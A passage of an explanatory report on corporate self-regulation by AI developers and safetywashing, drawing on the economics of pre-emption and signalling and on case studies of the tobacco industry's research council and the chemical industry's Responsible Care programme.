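# Corporate self-regulation of AI and the publicising of safety research to protect reputation

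## What self-regulation is and why firms take it up

In corporate self-regulation, a firm, or an industry acting together, writes rules for its own conduct, checks whether it keeps them and deals with breaches itself. Lawyers, advertisers, stockbrokers and chemical makers have all done this, with results that vary widely by industry. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) do it too. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, write safety frameworks, which are published policies that set out which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. They make voluntary commitments, which are public promises that carry no legal penalty of their own if broken. They also publish much research on the risks of their products, and pay for research on how governments should regulate them.

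Self-regulation is good for a company's reputation, and companies advertise it partly for that reason. This publicity is weak evidence of how serious a safety programme is, because a firm would want people to know about its programme even if it were hollow. Critics speak of safetywashing when a company presents work as a contribution to safety although the work contributes little or serves another purpose. To judge when the charge is fair, it helps to know what a firm could gain from restraining itself, and whether a careless firm could get the same benefit just by claiming to do so.

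### Who writes, checks and enforces the rules

In this report, self-regulation means rules on conduct that a firm or an industry writes, monitors and enforces for itself. Lawyers usually use the term more narrowly, for rules that bind a group. A law-and-economics reference entry hosted by FindLaw, for example, uses it for a collective constraint that does not come directly from government and that produces outcomes individual market behaviour would not. This report also counts rules that a firm sets for itself alone, because several of the best-known AI policies belong to single companies. Under outside oversight, a body that the regulated firms do not control, usually a government agency or a court, does the monitoring and enforcing. In co-regulation, which lies between the two, industry writes or applies the rules and government supervises or enforces them.

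| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation by one firm | The firm | The firm | The firm |
| Self-regulation by an industry | A trade association or group of firms | The members or their association | The association, through peer pressure or expulsion |
| Co-regulation | Industry, or government with industry filling in the detail | Industry under government supervision, or government | Government, or industry under its supervision |
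| Outside oversight | A legislature or agency | An agency | An agency or court |

Real arrangements combine features from different rows of the table. A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-funded body that can make rules for its members and punish breaches. It may work alone or under a government agency. In a third-party audit, an outside body examines a company's conduct or products against a stated standard. This changes who checks compliance, but not who writes or enforces the rules. A backstop is a public authority that can step in when self-regulation fails. It may affect how firms behave even if it takes no visible action for years.

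The line between self-regulation and government regulation can blur, as it does in the European Union's AI Act. The Act sets broad requirements, which technical standards and codes of practice turn into concrete duties. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that industry plays a large part in shaping these standards and codes, and that the Act relies on them more heavily than earlier European product law did. The paper calls industry's role "self-regulation", but the arrangement as a whole is co-regulation because public authorities enforce the result.

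Without a public authority to enforce them, self-regulatory rules bind only the firms that join. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI systems once they are in use, compares four scenarios and rates industry self-regulation the weakest. Reputation, contracts and pressure between firms can keep participants to their commitments, but they don't constrain a provider that stays out or someone who modifies a freely downloadable model and runs it on their own machines.

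### The reasons a firm might have

Business customers provide the plainest reason. Large companies hesitate to build AI into their operations because they cannot measure what might go wrong, according to Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, and some suppliers have offered unlimited indemnities to keep their sales up. They write a cautious buyer's valuation as

E(X) − λ × σ(X)

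where E(X) is the average return the buyer expects, σ(X) is the spread of possible returns, and λ measures how much the buyer dislikes uncertainty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank expects a system to earn it $10 million, with a spread of $8 million and a λ of 0.5. The system is then worth $6 million to the bank. If better testing halves the spread, the value rises to $8 million, although the model is no cleverer than before, and the developer can charge for part of the difference. Insurers and investors can apply similar pressure, through the premiums they set and the questions they ask before putting money in. But the formula covers the buyer's own gains and losses. Harm to strangers does not enter it unless somebody makes the buyer or the seller pay.

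Liability law gives firms some incentive to regulate themselves. A firm that expects lawsuits has reason to prevent accidents, and a record of testing may help it show a court that it took care. The incentive is weaker for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) suspect that companies will give too little weight to catastrophes for this reason.

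Research on risk can also help a company sell its products and recruit staff. A system that reliably does what its users want is both safer and easier to sell, so the same experiment may benefit the public and increase sales. Employees of technology companies have shown that they care about the social effects of what they build, and a firm competing for scarce researchers may need a credible safety programme to hire and keep them, whatever its executives think of safety.

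Executives may share their staff's views. Askell and colleagues mostly analyse companies as if they were motivated only by profit, but they call this a worst case and say they don't find it plausible. They add that treating companies as pure profit-seekers can help make them so. All three worked at OpenAI, one of the companies in question, which is a reason to give their charitable view slightly less weight, but not to assume that conviction has no influence.

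Firms can also have a motive to regulate themselves when they share a reputation with the rest of their industry. Because outsiders cannot tell the firms apart, they all gain or lose standing together. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) treats this shared reputation as a commons, like a fishery that any one boat can ruin for the rest. It cites a 1985 study of product recalls by Jarrell and Peltzman. When one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell by 1 percent on average. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall. A careful firm in such an industry therefore has reason to join or found a body that polices other firms' conduct.

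Barnett and King point out that an association can protect its members' shared reputation by improving their conduct. It can also do so without changing their conduct, by pooling money for lobbying and advertising or by releasing reassuring information quickly after an accident. Members benefit either way, so a benefit to them is not evidence that anyone is safer.

The remaining motives concern the law. A firm may restrain itself to make a stricter law less likely or milder, which is pre-emption. Or it may expect a law in any case and want to influence what it contains, by developing a practice that legislators can copy or by paying for research that they will read. Microsoft called for rules on facial recognition that would oblige companies to invest in reducing the technology's risks. Askell and colleagues explain that safeguards against misuse may cost a company more than they bring in,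 unless regulation or liability changes that. If a rule binds every company, the first to adopt safeguards is no longer at a disadvantage.

### What pre-emption is worth

The value of pre-emption to a firm is easy to write down. Let p0 be the chance of a new law if the firm does nothing, p1 the chance if it takes some voluntary step, and L what the law would cost it. Without the step, the firm expects to lose p0 × L. With it, the firm pays the cost C of the step and still expects to lose p1 × L. The step therefore pays if

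C < (p0 − p1) × L

In a hypothetical case, a law would cost a firm $400 million, and a voluntary programme would cut the chance of the law passing from 50% to 30%. The programme would reduce the law's expected cost from $200 million to $120 million, so the firm should be willing to spend up to $80 million on it. This calculation leaves out public safety. Two programmes that influence legislators equally are worth the same to the firm, even if one does a great deal of good and the other does none, so the firm should prefer the cheaper one.

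The same calculation applies when a firm influences the content of a law. If the chance of a law stays at 50% but lawmakers model the law on the firm's programme, reducing the cost of compliance from $400 million to $250 million, the firm's expected gain is 50% of $150 million, or $75 million.

If an election then cuts the chance of a law to 5%, even a programme that removed this chance entirely would be worth no more than $20 million to the firm. A programme costing $60 million, which made sense before the election, would now lose money. If the chance falls to zero, pre-emption justifies no spending at all. This gives a rough test of motive. A firm that restrains itself only to prevent a law should relax when the threat fades, whereas a firm acting from conviction should carry on. The test is rough because a firm that restrains itself to satisfy its customers would also carry on, for as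 long as they noticed.

A firm has less reason to regulate itself when its rivals share the benefit. Suppose ten identical firms each face a law that would cost them $400 million, and each firm that adopts a $60 million self-regulation programme lowers the chance of the law by two percentage points. If all ten adopt it, the chance falls by 20 points, which is worth $80 million to each firm and leaves each $20 million better off. But a firm's own contribution is worth only 2% of $400 million to it, or $8 million. If the other nine adopt the programme, the tenth gains $72 million from the 18-point reduction and pays nothing. Benefiting from others' good conduct without paying for one's own is called free riding, and if all ten firms reason this way, none will adopt the programme.

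*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one AI developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry. Each developer gains from taking less care while its competitors suffer most of the harm, so developers would probably take much less care than is efficient. The paper proposes that government require insurance, preferably through a mutual insurer owned by the developers, so that no developer could avoid the insurer's safety terms by staying out. The insurer would also have official protection from antitrust law, which often prevents competitors from disciplining one another.

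The evidence conflicts on how far voluntary steps lower the chance of a law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest environmental programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking more drastic regulation, most strongly when every company in the industry had joined. If legislators will hold off only when every firm takes part, one firm's refusal defeats the whole effort, so a firm weighing $60 million against $80 million has reason to join rather than free ride.

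Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, looked for the same fall in support for government regulation with over 2,800 participants and mostly did not find it. Telling people about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste made no significant difference to their support for bottle-deposit laws. Telling them about Walmart's efforts on insecticides that harm bees raised support for regulation by about 3 points out of 100. These participants thought Walmart was less likely to oppose a law, which was associated with more support, but also that somebody was already fixing the problem, which was associated with less. When Kim and colleagues repeated the earlier experiment on a whole industry's action, they found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support fell by less than two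 points.

For the general public, then, p0 − p1 looks small and might even be negative. Kim and colleagues did not test officials or activists, and they say one can learn little from their results about firms that lobby regulators directly or persuade campaigners to change targets. If pre-emption works, it seems more likely to work on these groups than on the public.

Self-regulation that heads off a law is not necessarily bad for the public. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models a campaign for a new law as something like a competitor entering a market. Citizens must spend time and money to campaign, and firms can deter them by voluntarily restraining themselves enough that the extra gain from a law no longer justifies the effort. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a law would be worth $100 million to citizens and a campaign would cost them $30 million.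 Campaigning would leave them $70 million ahead, so a voluntary restraint worth slightly more than that is enough to deter them. They are no worse off than if they had campaigned, and the firms avoid both the law and the expense of opposing it. The paper derives conditions under which self-regulation, where it occurs, makes some people better off and nobody worse off, counting what both sides would have spent on influencing policy.

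The size of the concession depends on how easily citizens can organise. If the campaign would cost them $90 million, a restraint worth just over $10 million is enough. Maxwell and colleagues found a corresponding pattern in data on toxic chemicals, with firms cutting their releases when membership of conservation groups, a stand-in for the threat of regulation, rose.

For pre-emption to benefit citizens, they must also know what the firm's restraint is worth. If they mistake a restraint worth $10 million for one worth $70 million, they don't press for regulation and lose $60 million as a result. A firm would choose this harmful kind of pre-emption if it could get away with it. People outside the bargain, such as foreigners or later generations, can lose even when the citizens inside it judge correctly.

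### What makes an announcement believable

People outside a company find it hard to judge how safe its products are. Passengers cannot evaluate aviation software, and Askell and colleagues expect buyers of complex AI systems to be in much the same position. Regulators may be little better placed, and a developer can itself be wrong about what its system will do. Counting accidents is a poor way to judge safety when the harm from a single accident might be irreversible. If buyers cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, they will not pay more for care, so the careful developer has higher costs but no extra revenue.

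What the careful developer needs is a costly signal, an act that is believed because a careless firm would find it too expensive to copy. The expense alone is not what matters. An advertising campaign may cost a fortune and prove nothing, since any firm with the money can buy one. Let B be the benefit of being believed. A signal separates careful firms from careless ones only if

cost to a careful firm < B < cost to a careless firm

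Suppose that a reputation for safety would bring a developer $30 million in extra contracts, and that a glossy safety report costs $1 million to write whether or not the developer is safe. Safe and unsafe developers would then both publish one, so a reader couldn't use the reports to tell them apart.

By contrast, an outside audit has a higher expected cost for a careless firm than for a careful one if the auditor publishes the findings whatever they are. Suppose the fee is $5 million and a serious adverse finding would cost the firm $60 million in lost sales and lawsuits. If a careful firm has a 5% chance of such a finding and a careless firm has an 80% chance, the audit's expected cost is $8 million for the careful firm ($5 million plus 5% of $60 million) and $53 million for the careless one. The careful firm therefore volunteers, while the careless firm would lose money by copying it,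 even if customers still believed it was safe afterwards.

This reasoning depends mostly on the company having to publish the audit report regardless of the result. If it could withhold a bad report without outsiders knowing about the audit, a careless firm would risk only the $5 million fee for a 20% chance of a clean report worth $30 million. That chance is worth $6 million, so the careless firm would order an audit too. Similarly, a company that publishes ten reassuring studies has shown little if it was free to withhold a less reassuring one.

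Membership of an industry scheme can serve as a signal on similar terms. Drawing on the economist Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling, Barnett and King list four conditions. Joining must cost too much for poor performers. Good performers must gain more from joining than it costs them. Somebody credible, usually an outside auditor, must certify that members follow the rules. Customers, investors or campaigners must be able to reward or punish firms individually. A voluntary scheme that lacks these checks invites adverse selection, meaning that it tends to attract the firms with most to hide, because membership costs them no more than it costs other firms and is more useful to them.

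Secrecy often makes it hard for AI developers to prove that a system is harmless. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Miles Brundage, a co-author of the 2019 paper, points out that the necessary evidence may also expose trade secrets, private data or security weaknesses. A neutral auditor could examine the evidence and vouch for a claim without releasing everything it saw. Compulsory disclosure would also help, since no company would have to expose itself alone. Brundage takes some hope from arms control, where hostile states have let each other's inspectors into nuclear weapons facilities.

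### Who has to be convinced

A company may want the public, governments and its rivals to trust it, and what satisfies one may have no effect on another.

A good reputation with the public seems to give a company less political freedom than one might expect. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, Coca-Cola's pledges improved people's opinion of its morality and credibility but did not make it more persuasive for or against a bottle law. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment in seven countries, found that respondents on average preferred government to private authority over AI, and safety to innovation. Trust in technology firms had no significant association with support for regulation, so people can apparently think well of a company and still want somebody else to supervise it.

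Unlike the public, governments can demand documents, send inspectors and pass laws, but they are short of expertise. Askell and colleagues warn that a regulator who cannot assess how risky a system is may be too strict or too lax. Companies hold much of the missing knowledge, which makes their research useful to officials and also gives them influence over what officials come to see as the problem. A government is in a much stronger position if it can check a company's evidence, or commission someone else to do so, than if it has to take the company's summary on trust.

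Rivals need to know whether restraint will leave them behind. Askell and colleagues analyse this as a game between two companies, each of which either takes care or cuts corners. Write a for a company's payoff if both take care, b if it takes care alone, c if it cuts corners while the other takes care, and d if both cut corners. If p is the chance it gives to the other taking care, then taking care is the better choice when

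p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Five things make this more likely to hold, and each corresponds to a letter:

- High trust: the company is more confident that the other will take care (a higher p).
- Shared upside: mutual care is worth more (a higher a).
- Low exposure: a company that takes care alone loses less by it (a higher b).
- Low advantage: exploiting a careful rival brings in less (a lower c).
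- Shared downside: a race in which everybody cuts corners ends worse for everybody (a lower d).

In an invented example, two rival companies each choose whether to take care over safety or cut corners. A company earns $60 million if both take care, nothing if it alone takes care, $80 million if it alone cuts corners, and $20 million if both cut corners. Cutting corners is then better whatever the rival does, so trusting the rival doesn't change the choice. If customers and courts punish carelessness, so that cutting corners alone earns only $50 million, taking care becomes the better choice for a company that puts the chance of its rival taking care above two thirds. If both companies also come to fear that an unsafe race would end in disaster for the whole industry, and the payoff when both cut corners falls to $10 million, that threshold drops to one half. Trust and incentives can therefore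 partly substitute for each other. Changes in trust also reinforce themselves in either direction, since a company that sees its rival become more suspicious has reason to become more suspicious too.

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the model is simple. In practice, companies can take more or less care, and they deal with each other repeatedly. Repeated dealings usually encourage cooperation, because a firm that cheats can expect retaliation later, but a close race discourages it by raising what a company can win by cutting corners. The least realistic assumption for the AI industry seems to be that each company can see what the other is doing. A developer that cannot tell whether its rival skipped a test has little reason to assign a high probability, p, to the rival taking care, however sincere the rival may be. An audit with published findings would be as useful to that developer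 as to any customer.

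## The tobacco industry's research committee

In the early 1950s, American cigarette makers had a shared reputation to defend. Two surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, had linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and an article in a leading medical journal confirmed the link in 1950, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (2024). Smokers took notice as more evidence came out. *The historical decline of tobacco smoking among United States physicians* records that cigarette consumption fell by 6% in 1954 before rising again. The findings concerned cigarettes in general, so no company could clear itself by blaming a rival's brand.

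In December 1953 the heads of tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a joint response. John W. Hill, who ran the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, persuaded them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. On 4 January 1954 they published an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers, reaching an estimated 43 million people. They disputed the evidence linking smoking to cancer and said they believed their products did not injure health. They promised to pay for research into all phases of tobacco use and health, to appoint an advisory board of distinguished scientists with no stake in the industry, and to put a scientist of national repute in charge.

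In the Frank Statement, the tobacco companies promised to find out whether cigarettes caused disease, but they did not promise to change how they made or sold cigarettes. The statement was therefore hardly self-regulation in the sense of rules on conduct. For the next 45 years, the companies could point to a research programme as proof that they were keeping their promise.

### How the grants worked

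The companies set up and paid for the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which later became the Council for Tobacco Research. Clarence Cook Little, a well-known geneticist, was its first scientific director. University scientists applied for grants, and an advisory board of scientists from outside the industry decided which applications to fund. Recipients ran their own experiments and published their own findings.

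The fullest case for the council is in Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005), which the cigarette makers filed together in the US government's fraud suit against them. By their count, the council spent over $300 million between 1954 and 1999 on 1,335 grants to nearly 1,200 scientists at 300 institutions. The grants led to at least 6,400 publications, mostly in peer-reviewed journals.

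The government objected to the council's choice of questions, arguing that the companies had failed to fund independent research on the central one, whether smoking causes disease. Sheldon Sommers, the council's scientific director from 1981 to 1987, testified that relevance to smoking and health was not the main factor in rating applications, and that scientific merit counted as much or more. Philip Morris USA and its co-defendants answered, correctly, that insisting on merit is not fraudulent. But even if nobody steers it away from whether smoking causes disease, a board that selects for merit alone will fund plenty of good biology that has little to do with cigarettes, such as work on heredity or on how cancers begin in general.

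The companies also pointed out that many of the council's scientists reported links between smoking and disease, and that the Surgeon General, the US government's chief spokesman on public health, cited council-funded research hundreds of times. The government called no scientist to testify who had assessed the research as a whole. These points are fair, but they give the companies only a limited defence, because a scientist with a council grant could publish evidence against cigarettes in a journal while the companies went on telling smokers that the question was open.

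There is some evidence that the board was pressured over what it funded. In 1978 the council's lawyers advised against a proposal to study how nicotine affects the central nervous system. Sommers, then on the board, protested in a letter that the council might as well call itself the "Council for Legally Permitted Tobacco Research", and said he was thinking of leaving. The council funded the proposal two months later. The companies cited this episode as proof of the board's independence, and the board did win in that instance. But the episode also shows that lawyers were screening research proposals, and a less stubborn scientist might have dropped the matter and left no letter.

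The most disputed refusal concerned Microbiological Associates, a laboratory that exposed mice to cigarette smoke under contract to the council. In January 1979 Thomas Osdene, a Philip Morris scientist, complained in a memorandum that the programme seemed "misdirected" because its main mission appeared to be proving that smoking causes cancer. In 1980 the board turned down the laboratory's proposal for a third long-term study. The companies replied that nobody had shown that the board ever saw the memorandum, that the first study had produced no lung cancers, and that the laboratory's own project director thought the refusal reasonable. The council paid for the second study to be completed, and for the time two of the scientists spent writing a 1986 article that reported a weak cancer-causing effect. On this account the refusal is poor evidence of suppression. Osdene's memorandum is better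 evidence of what the industry wanted, because a company that wanted to know whether smoking causes cancer would not have thought such a programme misdirected.

### How the companies used the research

From 1966 to 1990 the council also ran a smaller programme called Special Projects, in which the advisory board had no say. The companies' brief describes these studies as legitimate work by independent scientists, funded "for litigation and regulatory purposes". Recipients were supposed to mention "Special Project" when they acknowledged the money, though few medical journal readers are likely to have known what the phrase meant. The two programmes had separate budgets, but both used the council's name, so research that the companies commissioned for their legal defence could benefit from the reputation of research that an outside board had chosen on merit.

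The grant list also helped companies facing a smoker's lawsuit or a hostile legislative committee, even without a study that cleared cigarettes. A company could show that it had spent a great deal of money, that respected universities had accepted it, and that the scientists were free to publish. A juror or legislator would find it hard to believe that such a company had something to hide. The 2005 brief likewise lists the totals for grants, scientists and papers to show that the companies had kept their 1954 promises. It says much less about what the 6,400 publications, taken together, had established about smoking.

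A grant cost the same whether or not the company behind it believed that cigarettes were harmless, so the $300 million was not a costly signal of that belief. It was also a small sum for a whole industry, averaging less than $7 million a year.

### What came out in court

For forty years outsiders had to judge the council mostly by what it published. In 1994 Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, received about 4,000 pages of internal documents from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. Researchers began publishing studies of such documents in 1995. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 46 states, which had sued to recover the cost of treating smokers. The settlement closed the council and led to the release of many more documents.

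Some of the documents concern voluntary rules rather than research. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025) describes a 1989 strategic plan, written for a large UK-based tobacco company, which showed that companies knew their voluntary agreements on packaging and marketing did not work. The companies promoted these agreements to prevent mandatory regulation and gain credibility with governments. The plan is unusually direct evidence of pre-emption, which outsiders otherwise have to infer from a firm's behaviour.

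The federal government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under a racketeering law, and a judge heard the case without a jury in a nine-month trial. Judge Gladys Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, ruled that the companies had schemed to defraud consumers. She found that they had privately recognised the growing evidence against cigarettes before 1964, but had begun a joint campaign in the 1950s to deny it. In finding 4034, which Blackstone Today's *DOJ's RICO Win Against Tobacco* (2009) reproduces, she wrote that over about fifty years various defendants "suppressed, concealed, and terminated scientific research" and destroyed documents to protect themselves in litigation and avoid regulation. In a passage that Discover's *Seven Days to Go* quotes, she described how the industry's lawyers had chosen friendly scientific witnesses, supported them with grants from industry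 research bodies and often hidden the connection.

Kessler found fraud in most but not all of the areas the government alleged, and she held one defendant, Liggett, not liable. She also accepted that scientists had reached no consensus before the Surgeon General's report of 1964, so promising more research was less absurd in 1954 than it looks now. According to the companies' brief, the government's own historian agreed on cross-examination that the companies had resolved in December 1953 to do good, independent science. Some of the council's founders may have meant what they said. The case against the companies is much stronger for the years after 1964, when they kept calling the question open although scientists had settled it.

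An appeal court unanimously upheld the finding of liability and almost all the remedies in 2009, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010. Kessler had ordered the companies to publish corrections about the harm and addictiveness of smoking. *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* reports that the first appeared in newspapers and on prime-time television in November 2017, nearly 64 years after the Frank Statement.

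### Whether money shaped the conclusions

The court's findings concern what companies did and intended, but do not measure how strongly industry funding was associated with particular scientific conclusions. The best-known attempt to measure this association concerns passive smoking, the breathing of other people's smoke, where the industry repeated its 1950s methods from the 1970s onwards. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, collected 106 review articles from 1980 to 1995. The author of a review article assesses existing studies rather than reporting a new experiment, so all these authors had much the same evidence to draw on.

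Two trained assessors scored each article for quality without knowing who had written it or what the study's hypotheses were. Barnes and Bero counted authors as affiliated with the industry if they were known to have received its money or taken part in activities it sponsored.

| Authors of the review | Concluded "not harmful" | Concluded otherwise | Share "not harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliated with the industry | 29 | 2 | 94% |
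| Not affiliated | 10 | 65 | 13% |

The odds of a "not harmful" conclusion were 29 to 2 for affiliated authors and 10 to 65 for the rest. Dividing one by the other gives

(29 / 2) ÷ (10 / 65) ≈ 94

Barnes and Bero estimated that the odds of a review concluding that passive smoking was harmless were 88.4 times as high if its authors were affiliated with the tobacco industry, after adjusting for the article's quality, topic, year and peer review status. News reports, including the BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, wrongly turned this odds ratio into "88 times more likely". Affiliated authors were about seven times as likely to reach that conclusion (94% against 13%). The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 16 to 477, because only two affiliated reviews concluded that passive smoking was harmful, but even the lower bound is a very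 large effect.

Affiliation was the only factor that predicted an article's conclusion. Neither quality nor peer review predicted it, so readers could not have used them to filter out the industry's influence. Disclosure would have helped, but three quarters of the articles did not list their funding sources.

The study can't establish how the association came about. The industry may have changed the minds of scientists it funded, or it may have found scientists who already doubted the danger and given them money and a platform. The second explanation doesn't require any scientist to have been dishonest. Either way, the industry's money increased the number of reassuring reviews, so the distinction matters little to readers of the reviews.

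### Sound papers that mislead together

The tobacco case shows that a body of research can mislead even when every paper in it is sound, because somebody chose which questions to study. This lesson is narrower but more useful than the common account of the case as one of fake science.

In a hypothetical set of a hundred competent studies on the causes of lung cancer, fifty would examine cigarettes and find serious harm. The other fifty would examine heredity, viruses and air pollution, and each would find that its own cause contributes a little. A funder with money for fifty studies could pay for five on cigarettes and forty-five on the other causes. Every published result would be correct, but nine in ten papers would implicate something other than cigarettes. Peer reviewers would not notice the imbalance because they judge one manuscript at a time, and repeating the experiments would only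 confirm the results.

A duty to publish every result would not help either. It works against a firm that hides a test result, as in the earlier example of the audit report, but here the funder chooses the questions before there is any result to hide. It would be better for somebody else to choose them, or at least for the funder to reveal which proposals it turned down. The council did have an outside board, which is probably why so much of its research was respectable. But the companies set the board's budget, lawyers advised on what it should fund, and the companies could commission other studies without asking it.

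### How far the comparison carries

Other industries have used similar methods, and sugar producers may have used them first. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* reports that they set up a research foundation in 1943, eleven years before the tobacco committee, and that the committee then hired the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla have compared tobacco's research funding with that of technology firms. But there are reasons to be careful with such comparisons.

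Nobody could make cigarettes safe, though this was less obvious at the time. *Obsolete tobacco control themes can be hazardous to public health* recalls that after the 1964 report there were earnest hopes of reducing the risk, and that the National Cancer Institute invited the companies to help plan a less hazardous cigarette. Those hopes were mostly disappointed, and Kessler eventually barred the companies from using terms such as "light" and "low tar". An honest answer to the council's central question therefore threatened the whole business. A firm that can fix the problems its researchers find has less reason to avoid such a question, because the research may give it a better product to sell, though it may still avoid questions whose answers would be expensive.

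The documents are also exceptional, because few industries have had to open their files on this scale. The tobacco companies' outward behaviour (a research fund, an eminent director, a long list of papers) is what one would also expect from a sincere industry. Resemblance to the council is therefore weak evidence of fraud, though it is a reason to ask who chose the research questions.

Selective funding could do more damage than it did in the tobacco case if outsiders can study a product only with the firm's permission. Scientists didn't need the tobacco companies' cooperation to find out that smoking kills, because they could compare the death rates of smokers and non-smokers. The companies delayed public acceptance of this finding but could not stop others from making it. In this respect, tobacco may be too encouraging a model.

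## The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Unlike the cigarette makers, American chemical companies responded to public distrust by adopting rules for how they operated. Members of their programme, Responsible Care, promised to prevent accidents and reduce pollution. US law already made chemical plants report their toxic releases to the government, so researchers could later check whether members had cut their releases faster than other companies.

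### How one company's disaster hurt the rest

On 3 December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. It killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people, according to Barnett and King, and injured many thousands more. Union Carbide's chairman, Warren Anderson, said that this was "an industry issue" and not a Carbide issue. He had an obvious interest in spreading the blame, but the accident did soon affect other companies. Insurers grew reluctant to cover anything connected with chemicals, even operations that posed no danger to the public. A vice president of Dow Chemical recalled realising that Dow could have the best record in the world and still suffer if another company had an accident.

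In opinion polls, favourable views of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, while unfavourable views rose from 40% to 58%, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies.

Drug companies also make chemical products that kill people, but they have never needed a programme like Responsible Care. Nash (2002), in *Industry Codes of Practice*, suggests that this is because patients feel the benefit of a medicine themselves. Chemical makers sell mostly to other manufacturers, so the public hears about their leaks but doesn't notice their products.

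The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's trade association (now the American Chemistry Council), launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Its stated purposes were to improve members' environmental and safety performance and thereby to improve the public's view of them. Critics thought only the second was real. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, in *Irresponsible Care*, described the programme as a way to deflect criticism, and one academic who studied the association's confidential documents concluded that it was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. A company might well have wanted both, and the programme's rules are a better guide than its founders' motives to what the programme could achieve.

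### What members had to do

Members signed up to ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained over 100 management practices. The codes covered relations with neighbouring communities, pollution prevention, process safety, employees' health, distribution, and "product stewardship", which meant taking some responsibility for how suppliers and customers handled chemicals.

The codes required companies to have certain procedures but did not specify what results to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. As King and Lenox point out, a company could meet this requirement by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

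Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to check. At first, companies had no deadline for putting the codes into practice, and only a consultant who added up the results knew how any individual company was doing. The association's policy was to remove members that persistently ignored the codes, but in the programme's first decade it expelled nobody. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another, and an association that depends on membership fees has reason to be lenient.

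A careless firm could therefore join almost as cheaply as a careful one, which is the condition for adverse selection. But the programme might still have worked. The association held thousands of meetings, where chief executives would not have wanted to look bad in front of their peers. Managers might also have come to care more about pollution, or learned cheaper ways to reduce it from companies that had made more progress.

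### Whether members cleaned up faster

King and Lenox tested these possibilities with the Toxic Release Inventory, the government's record of toxic releases from individual plants. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, covering three years before the programme began and seven after. The programme had 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Most were large, and together they owned about a third of the plants.

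King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity because the inventory includes both chemical weapons ingredients and food colouring, which makes total pounds a misleading measure of pollution. Each chemical's weight was the inverse of the spill size that triggers an emergency report, which ranges from one pound for the most dangerous substances to 5,000 pounds for mild ones. A pound of arsenic thus counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

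They also needed to compare like with like, since a large plant pollutes more than a small one and some products are dirtier to make than others. For each narrow sector and each year, they estimated how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally release. A plant's score was then

relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions

A positive score meant the plant was dirtier than others of its size making similar products. A firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, with more weight given to larger plants.

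The firms that joined were larger, better known and more concentrated in chemicals than those that did not, as one would expect of firms with the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Members also tended to operate in the more polluting sectors, and to pollute more than other firms within those sectors. This is consistent with adverse selection, but firms with pollution problems may also have joined because they had the most to learn from others.

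In King and Lenox's main analysis, members improved slightly more slowly than non-members after joining, and the gap was statistically significant. It was no longer significant when they allowed for fixed differences between firms, so they were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm. They were more confident that it had not helped members improve faster.

After 1989, the annual rate at which non-member firms reduced their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the rate for members rose by less than 2. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. Members could truthfully advertise large reductions, but non-members were making them too. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may even have helped to reduce non-members' emissions, by turning the attention of campaigners and regulators towards those firms.

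Members may have reported their releases more carefully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier in these results than they were. They may also have already made the easy reductions, which would slow further progress. The analysis explains only a small part of the variation in improvement between firms, partly because emissions tend to fall in jumps when a plant installs new equipment. The codes also covered more than toxic releases. Researchers who interviewed 16 medium-sized members in 1995 found that some had changed very little inside their plants, but Nash notes that all 16 had started to audit the safety of the carriers that transported their chemicals.

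### Allowing for who joined

The most serious difficulty is that firms chose whether to join. If they joined because they were struggling to reduce pollution, members would improve slowly even if the programme helped them. If they were about to clean up anyway, they would improve quickly even if the programme had no effect.

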